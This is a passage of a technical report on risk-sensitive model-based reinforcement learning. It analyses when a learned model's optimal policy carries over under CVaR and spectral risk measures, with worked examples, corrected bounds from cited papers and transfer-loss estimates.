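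### A model that hides the risk

Kastner and colleagues use an example with one state and two actions. Action a always gives a reward of 0, and action b is the earlier coin game, which gives a reward of +1 or −1 at every step, with a discount factor of ½. In the model, b always gives a reward of 0. Every policy has a mean return of 0 in both the true environment and the model, so the model is value-equivalent. But always taking b gives a return spread evenly over [−2, 2] in the true environment and exactly 0 in the model.

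In this version the planner is indifferent between the actions, so its bad choice could depend on how it breaks the tie. Adding 0.05 to every reward of b, in both processes, removes the tie. In the model, always taking b then returns 0.1 with certainty and always taking a returns 0, so the planner chooses b under every spectrum. In the true environment, b's return is spread evenly over [−1.9, 2.1]. Its mean is 0.1, as the model predicts, but its CVaR at 0.1 is −1.7.

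No policy has a higher CVaR at 0.1 than always taking a, even if it keeps track of past rewards. CVaR at 0.1 is the lowest expected return an adversary can produce by multiplying the probability of any run by up to 10. The adversary can make the agent's first use of b a certain loss just by doubling the probability of the runs where it loses. If the discount has reached c by then, the loss reduces the return by 0.95c, and later rewards add back at most 0.05c on average. Any policy that ever takes b therefore has a CVaR below 0. The transfer loss is exactly 1.7.

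If the bonus on b is d instead of 0.05, b's CVaR at level α is 2d − 2(1 − α). At α = 0.1, the bonus must exceed 0.9 for b to be worth choosing, but in the model any positive bonus is enough. With a bonus of 0.05, the model misleads the planner at every α below 0.95.

Checking the model against average returns would not reveal the problem, because the agent's average return over many runs of the policy would be 0.1, as the model predicted. More training data would not help either, because the model already satisfies its criterion exactly.

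This model meets even the stricter definition from 2020. Its mean rewards are correct, and so are its transitions, because there is only one state. Its Bellman operators therefore match the true ones for every policy and every function. Because the 2020 framework describes rewards only by their averages, it counts this model as perfect.

Value equivalence also permits the opposite error. Suppose the true return of b is always d, but the model adds a spurious ±1. An agent planning for CVaR at 0.1 will then reject b unless d is above 0.9, and can give up a guaranteed return of almost 1.8.

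Randomness in the transitions can disappear in the same way, with larger losses. Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe and a risky action, and the discount factor is 0.9. After the choice it stays in one state for ever. The risky action leads with probability 0.9 to a state that pays 1 at every step, and with probability 0.1 to a state that pays −1. The safe action costs 0.01 and leads to a state that pays 0.8. A value-equivalent model can send the risky action to this last state too:

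| Action | True mean | True CVaR at 0.1 | Return in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 7.19 | 7.19 | 7.19 |
| Risky | 7.20 | −9 | 7.20 |

The model's optimal policy gains 0.01 on average and loses 16.19 by the chosen risk measure. The model still includes the disaster state, with its correct value of −10, but contains no path to it from the starting state.

A value-equivalent model misleads a risk-averse planner when the policy with the higher mean also has the worse tail. In the three-state example, the model removes all the randomness, but the first action is better than the second at every quantile, so a planner with any spectrum still makes the right choice.

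### Only the mean is safe in every case

Kastner and colleagues asked which risk measures guarantee that an optimal policy in any value-equivalent model of any process is also optimal in that process. They state in Proposition 3.1 that such a measure must be an increasing function of the mean.

The main step is a proof by contradiction. Suppose a measure ρ is safe but depends on something besides the mean. Then some pair of reward distributions has the same mean m but different scores. Consider a process with one state, two actions and a discount factor of 0, so that only the first reward counts. The first action's reward follows the lower-scoring distribution, and the second action's reward follows the other. A model in which both actions always give a reward of m is value-equivalent to this process. All policies have the same return in the model, so always taking the first action is optimal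 for ρ there. But the second action scores higher in the true process, which contradicts the assumption that ρ is safe.

A safe measure must therefore have the form ρ = g(mean). The proof that g must be increasing has a gap. It relies on the claim that if g ranks a lower mean above a higher one, the action with the higher mean is optimal in the model. But the planner uses ρ in the model too, so it would choose the action with the lower mean there, as it should in the true environment. Every function of the mean is safe, including a decreasing one, because each policy has the same score in both processes. Ruling out a decreasing g requires the separate assumption that a higher certain return never scores lower, which is part of the monotonicity axiom.

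A spectral risk measure gives a return that is certain to be m the score m. As a result, the mean is the only spectral measure for which a model with correct average returns is always safe to plan with. If the planner is even slightly risk-averse, a policy that is optimal in the model is no longer guaranteed to be optimal in the real decision process.

### How much the planner can lose

The two-action example also allows an exact calculation. Go back to the version without a bonus, and let b pay +R_max or −R_max. With γ = ½, the return of always taking b has the quantile function (2u − 1)R_max/(1 − γ). No policy can score above 0, because every policy has mean 0 and a spectral measure never exceeds the mean. Always taking a scores exactly 0. If the planner breaks the model's tie in favour of b, its transfer loss is

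(1 − 2∫₀¹ uφ(u) du) × R_max/(1 − γ).

For CVaR at level α, the integral is α/2 and the first factor is 1 − α. For a mixture of CVaRs, it is 1 minus the average level in the mixture. The spectra compared earlier give these losses:

| Spectrum | Share of R_max/(1 − γ) | Loss when b pays ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Dual-power, ν = 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Mean-CVaR, half of each, α = 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
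| Exponential, λ = 5 | 0.61 | 1.23 |
| CVaR at α = 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.60 |

Kastner and colleagues used the same example to prove a lower bound, their Proposition 3.2. In a version dated July 2023, they state that for any spectrum that puts no weight on the best fraction ε of returns, some process has a value-equivalent model with a transfer loss of at least εR_max/(1 − γ). The least cautious of these spectra weights the other quantiles equally, so it is CVaR at level 1 − ε, for which the exact formula also gives a loss of εR_max/(1 − γ).

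The revision of December 2023 extends the result to spectra that put a little weight, at most δ, on the top quantiles. The new bound is

ε(1 − δ(1 − ε)) × R_max/(1 − γ),

and it cannot be right as printed. The mean has φ = 1 everywhere, so it qualifies with δ = 1, and the bound then promises a loss of ε²R_max/(1 − γ). But a planner that maximizes the mean in a value-equivalent model loses nothing.

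The error lies in the weights that the proof gives to the quantiles. It leaves a total weight of 1 on the lower quantiles and adds δ on the top fraction ε, so the weights add up to 1 + δε. To bring the total back to 1, the lower quantiles must share a weight of 1 − δε. Putting those weights into the exact formula gives

ε(1 − δ) × R_max/(1 − γ),

which is zero for the mean and matches the earlier result when δ = 0. The printed bound is too high by δε² times R_max/(1 − γ). The definition in the revision also has a slip. It states the condition as φ(ε) ≤ δ, whereas the proof needs φ to be at most δ on the top fraction ε, from 1 − ε upwards. The conference page for Kastner and colleagues' paper, at NeurIPS 2023, carries no correction notice.

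The corrected bound still supports the conclusion that the possible loss grows as the spectrum moves weight away from the best returns. It is only a lower bound on the worst case. In the example with the safe and risky actions, R_max/(1 − γ) is 10 and the loss at α = 0.1 is 16.19, above the 9 that the two-action formula would give.

For stationary policies, the transfer loss is also at most 2D, where D is the most by which ρ can fall below the mean for any distribution of returns between −R_max/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ). This assumes that returns in the model stay in that range too. The model's optimal policy π̃ scores at least as high in the model as the truly optimal π\*, so the mean of π̃ is at most D below the mean of π\*. The true score of π̃ is at most another D below its own mean, and π\* cannot score above its mean, which gives the bound.

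This limit is useless for strong risk aversion. For CVaR at 0.2, 2D is 3.2 times R_max/(1 − γ), more than the range of returns. But the limit is reassuring for spectra close to the mean. For a mixture with weight 0.95 on the mean and 0.05 on CVaR at 0.2, 2D is only 0.16 times R_max/(1 − γ), and the loss in the two-action example is 0.04 times R_max/(1 − γ). The printed bound, with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.95, would require a loss of 0.65 times R_max/(1 − γ), more than any process can produce.

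Kastner and colleagues also looked for the effect in experiments. One of their grid worlds has four rooms and a goal, and every move has a 20 percent chance of going in a random direction. They made some squares risky by attaching a small reward to an intended move and a large penalty to a slip, so that the average reward was slightly positive. A risk-neutral agent should walk through these squares and a cautious one should go around them, but a value-equivalent model only has to preserve the positive average.

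In this world and two others, policies planned for CVaR in learned value-equivalent models had worse CVaR at level 0.5 than policies from models that had also learned the second moment of the return, a simple case of the proposed remedy. In a simulated option-trading task, adding a value-equivalent model to an existing algorithm gave poor results at low CVaR levels, even though the model had the same amount of data as its competitor. The grid-world models matched values for only 1,000 randomly chosen policies, so some of their worse results may come from ordinary fitting errors rather than from value equivalence itself.

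MuZero and its descendants kept optimizing the mean for years after these experiments. In *RiskZero*, Yassin and Wen describe their system as the first risk-sensitive method in the MuZero family. It learns distributions instead of MuZero's averages.

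## What a model must get right for its optimal policy to carry over

A model can give the correct average return for a policy and still get its risk wrong. The most direct remedy is to require correct return distributions. Kastner and colleagues proved that this is enough to plan optimally for every risk measure, as long as the planner considers only stationary policies. But nobody can learn whole distributions exactly, and if the agent keeps track of its rewards, the model must get more than the return distributions right.

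### Matching whole return distributions

A model is distribution-equivalent if it predicts the true return distribution of every stationary policy from every state. The model that replaces the ±1 coin game with a constant 0 is not distribution-equivalent.

The requirement still allows some errors. In the earlier example with two rooms and a pit, one candidate model is wrong about which room the agent enters but gives the pit its correct probability of 0.1. If each room is worth exactly 10 whatever the agent does there, this error doesn't affect the return, which is 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1 in both processes.

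Theorem 4.3 of Kastner and colleagues states that a policy that is optimal for any risk measure ρ in a distribution-equivalent model is also optimal for ρ in the true environment. Let π̃ be the model's optimal policy and π any other stationary policy. Then

true score of π = model score of π ≤ model score of π̃ = true score of π̃.

The two equalities hold because ρ depends only on the return distribution, which is the same in both processes. The proof doesn't require ρ to be spectral, so the result also covers value at risk and mean minus variance. It also extends to approximate planning, since a policy π̃ that scores within ε of the best in the model also scores within ε of the best in the true environment.

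The theorem assumes that a single stationary policy is optimal from every starting state, but such a policy may not exist. In the earlier two-stage gamble, always gambling is the best stationary policy for CVaR at 0.5 from the start, but declining is better from the later decision state. Kastner and colleagues handle such cases by showing that if one policy scores at least as high as another from every state in the model, it also does so in the true environment. A designer who cares about a single starting state doesn't need this extension, because the comparison above holds for each starting state separately.

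### Why nobody can learn such a model exactly

Exact return distributions are usually too complex to compute. Even if the initial distributions fit a fixed format, applying the distributional Bellman equation once usually produces a distribution that doesn't fit it. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) conclude in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that approximation is unavoidable.

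A common method compresses the distribution of returns after every step to N equally likely values, placed at evenly spaced quantiles. If the returns span a range of length Δ, one compression moves the quantiles by at most Δ/(2N) on average. Marthe and colleagues prove that over H undiscounted steps these errors add up to at most HΔ/(2N). They tested this bound on a chain of 70 rewards, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, using 1,000 quantiles, and the actual error was about half the bound. A spectral risk measure can multiply this error by up to φ(0), which is 1/α for CVaR at level α.

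A designer who can only compare compressed distributions cannot distinguish two models whose compressed distributions are the same. Kastner and colleagues show that matching compressed distributions is equivalent to matching the finite list of statistics that the compression preserves, provided that different values of the statistics give different compressed distributions. The designer therefore needs to know which finite lists of statistics are enough for the model's optimal policy to carry over.

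### Matching a list of statistics

A statistic-equivalent model correctly predicts chosen statistics of every stationary policy's return. If the mean is the only statistic chosen, this is value equivalence. Choosing more statistics brings the model closer to distribution equivalence.

Proposition 5.10 of Kastner and colleagues identifies risk measures that such a model can handle. Suppose the list is ψ₁, …, ψₘ and the risk measure is a linear combination of its members,

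ρ = a₀ + a₁ψ₁ + … + aₘψₘ.

Every stationary policy then has the same score in the model as in the true environment, so the model's optimal policy carries over by the same comparison as before.

The comparison also works if ρ is a nonlinear function of the matched statistics. Kastner and colleagues need this wider version for their example of planning for the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They cite the proposition to show that matching the mean and the second moment, E[G²], is enough. Their conclusion is correct, but the proposition as stated doesn't cover it, because the variance is the second moment minus the square of the mean, which is not a linear combination of the two statistics. The linear condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, contrary to their remark that the choice of statistics "exactly determines" which risk measures a planner can use.

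Adding the second moment exposes the model that hides the coin game. Let M(s) be the second moment of the return from state s under a fixed policy. Squaring R + γG(S′) and taking the expectation gives

M(s) = E[R² + 2γRV(S′) + γ²M(S′)],

where V is the expected return. In the coin game R² is always 1, V is 0 and γ is ½, so M = 1 + M/4 and therefore M = 4/3. In the misleading model M is 0.

### Statistics that have their own Bellman equation

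The equation for M uses only the rewards, the transitions, the discount factor, and the first two moments at the next state. A list of statistics is Bellman-closed if one can calculate its values at a state from its values at the next states, without knowing anything else about the return distributions there. The mean is Bellman-closed by itself, but the second moment must be paired with the mean because its equation uses both. The first m moments are together Bellman-closed for any m, because expanding (R + γG)ᵐ produces no power of G above m.

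A Bellman-closed list is much easier to work with because a designer can check a model's statistics one step at a time, by testing whether their true values satisfy the model's own Bellman equation. Researchers train value-equivalent models this way, and Kastner and colleagues extend the method to Bellman-closed lists of continuous statistics.

Such lists are rare. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* considers statistics of the form E[h(G)], where G is the return. Its Theorem 4.3 states that, with discounting, every finite Bellman-closed list of these statistics carries the same information as the first few moments. This is because one step of the process replaces h(z) with h(r + γz), and the list must express this new function for every possible reward r. If h is a polynomial, the new function is a polynomial of the same degree. If h(z) = e^(λz), the new function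 is a multiple of e^(λγz), whose exponent has a different coefficient unless γ = 1. Marthe and colleagues accordingly find that Bellman-closed lists can include exponential utilities as well as moments only when there is no discounting.

The expected shortfall E[(b − G)⁺], which planning for CVaR relies on, fails for a similar reason. The remaining target changes after every reward, so the shortfall below b depends on the shortfall below a different target at the next state. Repeating this step adds further targets, so a list that includes one target would have to include infinitely many.

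Some statistics outside this class are Bellman-closed. The lowest possible return from a state, for example, is the lowest possible value of the reward plus γ times the lowest return from the next state. A model that gives every stationary policy its true lowest return is therefore enough for an agent that cares only about the worst case. But *Bellman Unbiasedness* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) points out that the minimum is hard to learn, because it can't be estimated from samples without bias. The lowest return in a sample is on average too high, since samples often miss rare low returns. Among the statistics the paper considers, only moments are both Bellman-closed and possible to estimate without bias.

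Quantiles are not Bellman-closed. For example, the medians at two next states don't determine the median of a mixture of the two distributions. Marthe and colleagues say only that quantiles and CVaR are not known to belong to any Bellman-closed list, while Cho and colleagues state that no additional statistics can make a list with a quantile Bellman-closed. The second claim must assume reasonably well-behaved statistics. Otherwise, the list could in principle be made Bellman-closed by adding a single real number whose digits encode the entire distribution, although that number would be unusable in practice.

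### Why moments are not enough

Moments are linear in mixtures, which means that if a fair coin decides between two return distributions, each moment of the result is the average of the two separate moments. CVaR is not linear in mixtures. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with CVaR at 0.5. A certain return of 0 scores 0, and an equal chance of −1 or 2 scores −1, so the agent prefers the certain return. Now suppose a fair coin first decides whether the agent gets a return of 2 instead of the chosen option. The first option becomes an equal chance of 0 or 2, which still scores 0. The second becomes −1 with probability ¼ and 2 otherwise, which scores 0.5, so the preference reverses. A measure that is linear in mixtures cannot produce this reversal, because mixing both options with the same third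 one would preserve their order.

The mean is the only spectral risk measure that is linear in mixtures. Suppose a return is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A linear measure must give it the value p. A spectral measure gives it the total weight on the best fraction p of quantiles, which equals p for every p only if φ is 1 everywhere. So no spectral measure except the mean can be a linear combination of moments, and Proposition 5.10 doesn't apply to the rest.

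This leaves open whether some nonlinear formula could recover a spectral measure from finitely many moments, as the variance formula does. The following two return distributions show that the first two moments don't determine CVaR:

| | Possible returns | Mean | Second moment | CVaR at ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True environment | 0 with probability ¼, 2 with probability ¾ | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Model | 1 with probability ¾, 3 with probability ¼ | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |

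Suppose the agent chooses once between this gamble and a guaranteed return of 0.9. Every policy's return has the correct mean and second moment in the model. If the agent uses the model to maximize CVaR at level ¼, it takes the gamble, whose CVaR in the model is 1. The gamble's true CVaR is 0, so the transfer loss is 0.9.

Matching more moments doesn't remove the problem. If we weight the whole numbers from 0 to n by the binomial coefficients 1, n, n(n − 1)/2 and so on, then rescale the weights on the even numbers and on the odd numbers to total 1 each, the two resulting distributions have the same first n − 1 moments. The table above is the case n = 3. For n = 4, the even numbers give 0, 2 and 4 with probabilities ⅛, ¾ and ⅛, and the odd numbers give 1 and 3 with equal probability. Their first three moments agree, but their CVaRs at level ⅛ are 0 and 1. At level ½ the order reverses, and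 the CVaRs are 1.5 and 1.

The same idea shows that finitely many moments do not determine the score under any fixed spectrum φ other than the mean's. Suppose a distribution gives every whole number from 0 to n some probability, and a little probability is shifted from the odd numbers to the even ones in these proportions. The first n − 1 moments stay the same, but the score changes at a rate that depends on φ at the starting distribution's cumulative probabilities. If φ is not constant, some starting distribution makes this rate nonzero. Only the infinite list of all moments determines every distribution on a bounded range.

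A designer who has a model with two correct moments can still plan with a cautious substitute for CVaR. Among all distributions with mean m and standard deviation σ, the lowest possible CVaR at level α is

m − σ√((1 − α)/α).

The minimum occurs when the worst fraction α of returns has one value and the rest have another. Because this score depends only on the mean and the variance, the best stationary policy under it carries over. The score is also a lower bound on the policy's true CVaR. In the example, it is 1.5 − 0.87 × 1.73 = 0 for the gamble in both processes, so the agent correctly takes the certain 0.9. However, the score can be far too pessimistic about other distributions, and like mean minus variance, it can reject a gamble that cannot leave the agent worse off.

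### Matching CVaR itself

Proposition 5.10 doesn't require the list to be Bellman-closed, so the simplest list for CVaR at level α contains only that CVaR. A model that gives this CVaR correctly for every stationary policy is enough. For the half-and-half mixture of the mean and CVaR at 0.2, the list needs both. Any spectral measure can serve as its own list.

But CVaR at a single level has no exact recursion of its own. Suppose a start state leads with equal probability to state X or state Y, with no reward or discounting on the way. Y always returns 4. Compare two versions of X:

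| Returns from X | CVaR at ½ from X | CVaR at ½ from Y | CVaR at ½ from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 or 10, equally likely | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The values at the next states are the same in both rows, but the value at the start differs, so no formula can calculate the last column from the two before it. In the second row, the returns of 10 are no longer in the worst half of all runs, and some of the returns from Y take their place.

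The recursion that Hau and colleagues examined calculates the CVaR of a fixed policy, but it uses other risk levels at the next states. In the first row it needs CVaR at level 1 from X, and in the second it needs level ½ from both states. A list covering every level the recursion might need must contain CVaR at all levels, which is equivalent to the whole distribution. For policies that choose actions by risk level, the recursion also leaves what Godbout and Durand call a "CVaR evaluation gap", so it is unsafe to use as a source of training targets for a model.

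The usual workaround is to fill in the missing information. The agent stores K quantiles for each state, treats them as K equally likely returns, applies the distributional Bellman equation and reads off the new quantiles. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* bounds the average error over these quantiles by

2R_max(5 − 2γ)/((1 − γ)²K).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, this is 640/K, so guaranteeing an average error of 0.1 takes 6,400 quantiles. Errors at individual quantiles can be larger, and CVaR at 0.1 uses only the lowest tenth of the quantiles. The mean can also be wrong, as in a five-state example from the same paper, where an agent that learned quantiles chose the action with the lower mean because its quantiles missed a long tail. These approximations are often accurate in practice, but a model fitted to them has no exact guarantee.

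### A gap for reward-tracking policies

Even a perfectly distribution-equivalent model can mislead an agent that keeps track of its rewards. The following example is original to this report. The discount factor is ½. From the start state, the agent receives a reward S and enters one of six equally likely branches. Every branch reaches the same state after two, three or four steps in total. There the agent chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble with equal chances of +48 and −16, and the run ends.

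Discounting makes the gamble worth less in the longer branches. Seen from the start, it pays +3D or −D, where the stake D is 4, 2 or 1 after two, three or four steps. The true environment and the model have the same six rewards and the same delays, but pair them differently:

| Reward S | −4 | −2 | −1 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True stake D | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Returns if the agent gambles | −5, −1 | −6, 10 | −3, 5 | 1, 9 | 2, 18 | 11, 15 |
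| Model's stake D | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Returns if the agent gambles | −6, 2 | −3, 1 | −5, 11 | −1, 15 | 5, 9 | 10, 18 |

A stationary policy has to gamble with the same probability whichever branch it came through. If it never gambles, its return is one of the six values of S in both processes. If it always gambles, its return in both processes is one of the same twelve equally likely values: −6, −5, −3, −1, 1, 2, 5, 9, 10, 11, 15 and 18. If it gambles with probability p, its return distribution is a mixture of these two. The shared state and the waiting states before it behave identically in both processes, so the return distributions match from every state and the model is distribution-equivalent.

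A reward-tracking policy can decide separately in each branch whether to gamble. For CVaR at 1/3, the best policy in the true environment gambles only after −4. Dividing each branch into two equally likely halves gives twelve returns, and the worst four are −5, −2, −2 and −1, which average −2.5. In the model, the same gamble has a stake of 2, so the worst four are −6, −2, −2 and −1, which average −2.75. The larger prize of +6 doesn't offset the larger loss, because winning gives a return of 2, which is outside the worst third.

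The search over targets confirms that no other policy does better. For each starting target b, the table shows b minus three times the lowest expected shortfall:

| Starting target | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True environment | −3.5 | −2.75 | −2.5 | −3 | −3.5 | −3.75 |
| Model | −3.5 | −3 | −2.75 | −2.75 | −2.75 | −3 |

The values follow straight lines between whole-number targets, and no target outside this range does better.

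Now suppose the agent can also leave at the start for a guaranteed −2.6. In the model, staying scores at most −2.75, so the planner leaves. In the true environment, staying would have scored −2.5, so the transfer loss is 0.1. The loss would be almost 0.25 if leaving were worth just over −2.75. Multiplying every reward by 100 would multiply these losses by 100.

Theorem 4.3 still holds here. Among stationary policies that stay, the best one never gambles and scores −3, so leaving is the best stationary policy in both processes. The theorem doesn't compare leaving with a policy that reacts to past rewards. Without the option to leave, a planner that chose a target of −1 or 0 in the model would still gamble only after −4 in the true environment. Its policy would be optimal, but the model would predict the wrong score for it.

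The error goes undetected because stationary policies don't reveal which rewards go with which delays. If every branch took the same time, the stake would be the same everywhere, and the correct distribution of S would be enough. The example also assumes the environment draws the reward and the branch's length together. Kastner and colleagues draw the reward and the next state separately, but a small change adapts the example to their setting. Both processes then contain twelve branch states, each with its own fixed reward and delay. The true start state leads to six of them and the model's to the other six.

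### Conditions that cover every policy

The strongest sufficient condition is that the model has the correct joint probabilities of the reward and next state for every state and action. The probability of any partial run is the product of these probabilities and the policy's action probabilities, so every policy, including one that uses the full history, has the same return distribution in the model as in the true environment. The comparison of scores therefore applies to all policies and all risk measures. The model doesn't need to learn the reward collected so far or the current discount, because the agent can calculate both from the rewards it observes.

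A model with correct reward probabilities and correct transition probabilities can still get risk wrong if it ignores the dependence between the reward and the next state. Suppose rewards of +1 and −1 are equally likely, and that +1 always leads to a state that gives a reward of 2, while −1 always leads to one that gives −2. With a discount factor of ½, the return is 2 or −2, and its CVaR at 0.5 is −2. A model that draws the reward and the next state independently predicts returns of −2, 0 and 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, which gives a CVaR of −1. The mean return is 0 in both cases. Ávila Pires and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the reward and the next state as a joint draw.

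A weaker condition that also covers every policy is that the model gives every reward-tracking policy its true return distribution. This is distribution equivalence applied to an extended process whose state includes the collected reward and the discount. It is enough because, for any history-dependent policy, some reward-tracking policy has the same return distribution. *Provable Risk-Sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2024) states that such a reward-tracking policy exists for runs of fixed length without discounting, where the policy may also depend on the step number.

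The discounted case works in the same way. At each step, the new policy chooses actions with the probabilities that the old policy uses on average, given the current state and collected reward. It can do this because the discount identifies the step. Both policies then produce the same joint distribution of state and collected reward at every step. The collected reward converges to the return, so the return distributions also agree. This resembles the earlier argument about state-action frequencies, but conditioning on the collected reward preserves the whole return distribution.

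A model can meet this condition and still be wrong about irrelevant details, such as which of two equally good rooms the agent enters. The six-branch model does not meet it, because gambling only after −4 gives possible returns of −5 and −1 in the true environment but −6 and 2 in the model.

For CVaR alone, an even weaker condition is enough. The model only has to give the correct expected shortfall below b for every starting target b and every policy that depends on the state and the remaining target. The planner maximizes b minus 1/α times this shortfall, so its objective is then correct for every combination of policy and target. The model's best combination is therefore also best in the true environment.

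The step-by-step shortfall penalties described earlier turn the shortfall objective into an ordinary expected return on the extended process. A model that gives correct expected values for these penalties is therefore value equivalent on that process, which is enough for CVaR. Correct expected values for the original reward are not enough. The conversion works because expected shortfall below a target, unlike CVaR, is linear in mixtures. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that in discounted problems without a fixed end, their planning guarantees apply only to expected utilities, so they handle CVaR through the search over targets.

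For a mixture of finitely many CVaRs, the model must give every reward-tracking policy the correct expected shortfall below one target for each level under 1. If the mixture also puts weight on the mean, the model must give each of these policies the correct mean return too. A smooth spectrum requires the correct expected shortfall below every target. These shortfalls determine the whole return distribution, so the requirement is again distribution equivalence on the extended process.

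All of these conditions require exact equality. The formula for CVaR divides any error in the expected shortfall by α. Suppose one action always returns 0, and another returns −1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Their expected shortfalls differ by at most 0.01 for every target, but their CVaRs at level 0.01 are 0 and −1. Ávila Pires and colleagues state a bound of 4ε on the CVaR loss of a policy whose expected shortfall is within ε of the best. Here the bound would be 0.04, but choosing the second action loses 1, so the bound needs a factor of 1/α.

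## How much an inaccurate model can cost, and how much data prevents it

A model estimated from a finite sample almost never meets an exact equivalence condition, so a designer needs to know how quickly the transfer loss grows with the model's errors. For any spectrum with a finite φ(0), the loss is at most proportional to the error in the transition probabilities, but the constant is often large and grows with risk aversion and run length.

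### From transition errors to transfer loss

Take one policy, and let F⁻¹ and H⁻¹ be the quantile functions of its return in the true environment and in the model. Because φ never exceeds φ(0), the two spectral scores differ by at most

φ(0) × ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − H⁻¹(u)| du.

The integral is the Wasserstein distance used earlier, often called Wasserstein-1. The factor φ(0) is 1 for the mean, 1/α for CVaR and ν for the dual-power spectrum.

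To bound the distance, suppose the model has the correct rewards and its transition probabilities are off by at most ε in total variation. The rewards depend on the state and action and span a range Δ. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is also the smallest possible probability that two draws, one from each distribution, differ when they are drawn jointly, which is called coupling.

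Now run the policy in both processes with coupled transitions. While the two runs share the same history, the policy takes the same action in both, the rewards agree, and the next states differ with probability at most ε. If the runs first part after step t, the rewards up to step t are equal and each later reward differs by at most Δ. The returns then differ by at most

γᵗ⁺¹Δ + γᵗ⁺²Δ + … = γᵗ⁺¹Δ/(1 − γ).

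Multiplying by ε and adding over all t gives an average difference of at most γεΔ/(1 − γ)². The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average difference over all couplings, so it is no larger than this. The policy may use its entire history in this argument, so the result also covers policies that track reward.

Let D be φ(0) times this bound. Every policy's score in the model is then within D of its true score. The earlier comparison between the model's optimal policy and the truly optimal one still works, with an error of at most D for each of them:

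transfer loss ≤ 2D = 2φ(0)γεΔ/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.001, this allows a loss of up to 0.18 for the mean and up to 3.6 for CVaR at 0.05. Returns in this case span a range of 10.

The same bound holds for nested CVaR. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) proves a lemma of this type for a family of nested objectives that includes nested CVaR. A transition error changes one application of CVaR by at most ε/α times the range of values, Δ/(1 − γ). Discounting limits the sum of these changes over all steps to γ/(1 − γ) times the largest one. The factor 1/α does not compound over steps, because lowering the value of every next state by some amount lowers their CVaR by the same amount.

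If the planner finds only an approximately optimal policy, the gap between that policy's value and the optimal value in the model adds to the loss. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies this planning error for a tree search with a nested CVaR objective. After n simulated runs, the expected error in the value of the starting state is of order 1/√n.

### Errors in the rewards

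*Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar bound for static spectral measures and undiscounted runs of T steps. Its Lemma 5.3 limits the change in a policy's score to T × φ(0) times the transition and reward errors added up along an average run. An error in a state that the policy rarely visits therefore adds little to the bound.

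The lemma also allows errors in the rewards, measured by the largest gap between the true and modelled cumulative distribution functions. As stated, it fails for policies that react to rewards. Suppose the first reward is equally likely to be any of 0.00, 0.01, …, 0.99, and the model adds 0.005 to each value. The largest gap is 0.01. A policy then takes an action worth 1 if the first reward was a multiple of 0.01, and an action worth 0 otherwise. Its mean return is 0.995 higher in the true environment than in the model, but the lemma with T = 2 allows a difference of only 0.02. A coupling argument also fails here, because the policy never sees the same reward in both processes. The problem does not arise when the agent knows the rewards, as most of the later theorems assume.

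### When the bound is tight and when it is loose

Some processes come close to the bound. Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 at every step until it breaks, and 0 after that. Running it fast breaks it with probability 0.002 after each step, and running it slowly never breaks it. The model gives both speeds a 0.001 probability of breaking the machine, so each transition error is 0.001, as in the calculation above. Both speeds have the same return distribution in the model, so the planner may choose the fast one. With γ = 0.9, running fast instead of slowly lowers the mean return from 10 to 9.82 and CVaR at 0.05 from 10 to 6.69. These losses of 0.18 and 3.31 are close to the bounds of 0.18 and 3.6.

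This example has every feature that the bound assumes. The agent loses all its later rewards after one wrong transition, the errors occur in a state that it occupies from the start, and nearly all the damage falls in the worst 5 percent of runs. Few processes have all these features. In the earlier example with two rooms and a pit, one candidate model was wrong only about which of the two equally good rooms the agent would enter. The model's transition error was 0.4, but this had no effect on the return. With γ = 0.9 and Δ = 1, an error of that size would give a bound of 72 for the mean, about seven times the range of returns.

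The bound is also loose when the agent can recover. If a wrong turn affects only the next m rewards, the returns differ by at most mΔ instead of Δ/(1 − γ). A reward-tracking policy may not recover as easily, because it can choose different actions in two runs that meet again in the same state if they have collected different rewards.

The factor φ(0) is needed only when the model's error is concentrated in the worst quantiles. If the model overstates every quantile by 0.09, it overstates the spectral score by 0.09 under any spectrum.

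For the proportional hazard spectrum, φ(u) = cu^(c−1) with c below 1, φ(0) is infinite, so the bound gives no information. The effect of a rare event is still limited, because an event with probability p can lower the score by at most p^c times the range of returns. At c = 0.5, an event with probability 1 in 10,000 can lower the score by up to 1 percent of the range, which is 100 times the most it can lower the mean.

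### A rare event missing from the data

Suppose one action pays +1 in 99 percent of cases and −50 in the other 1 percent, and the alternative always pays 0.4:

| Action | Mean | CVaR at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.49 | −9.2 |
| Safe | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An agent tries the risky action 100 times and fits a model by counting. The bad result occurs with probability 0.01 on each try, so it is missing from the data 37 percent of the time. When it is missing, the model predicts +1 with certainty, and the planner chooses the risky action under every spectrum. For CVaR at 0.05, the transfer loss is then 9.6.

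If the bad outcome appears even once, the model's CVaR for the risky action is −9.2 or lower and the planner chooses correctly. The planner therefore loses 9.6 only if the bad outcome never appears, which has probability 37 percent, so its average loss is 3.5. A risk-neutral planner should take the risky action, but rejects it if the bad outcome appears twice or more, which happens 26 percent of the time. It loses 0.09 each time it does so, or about 0.02 on average.

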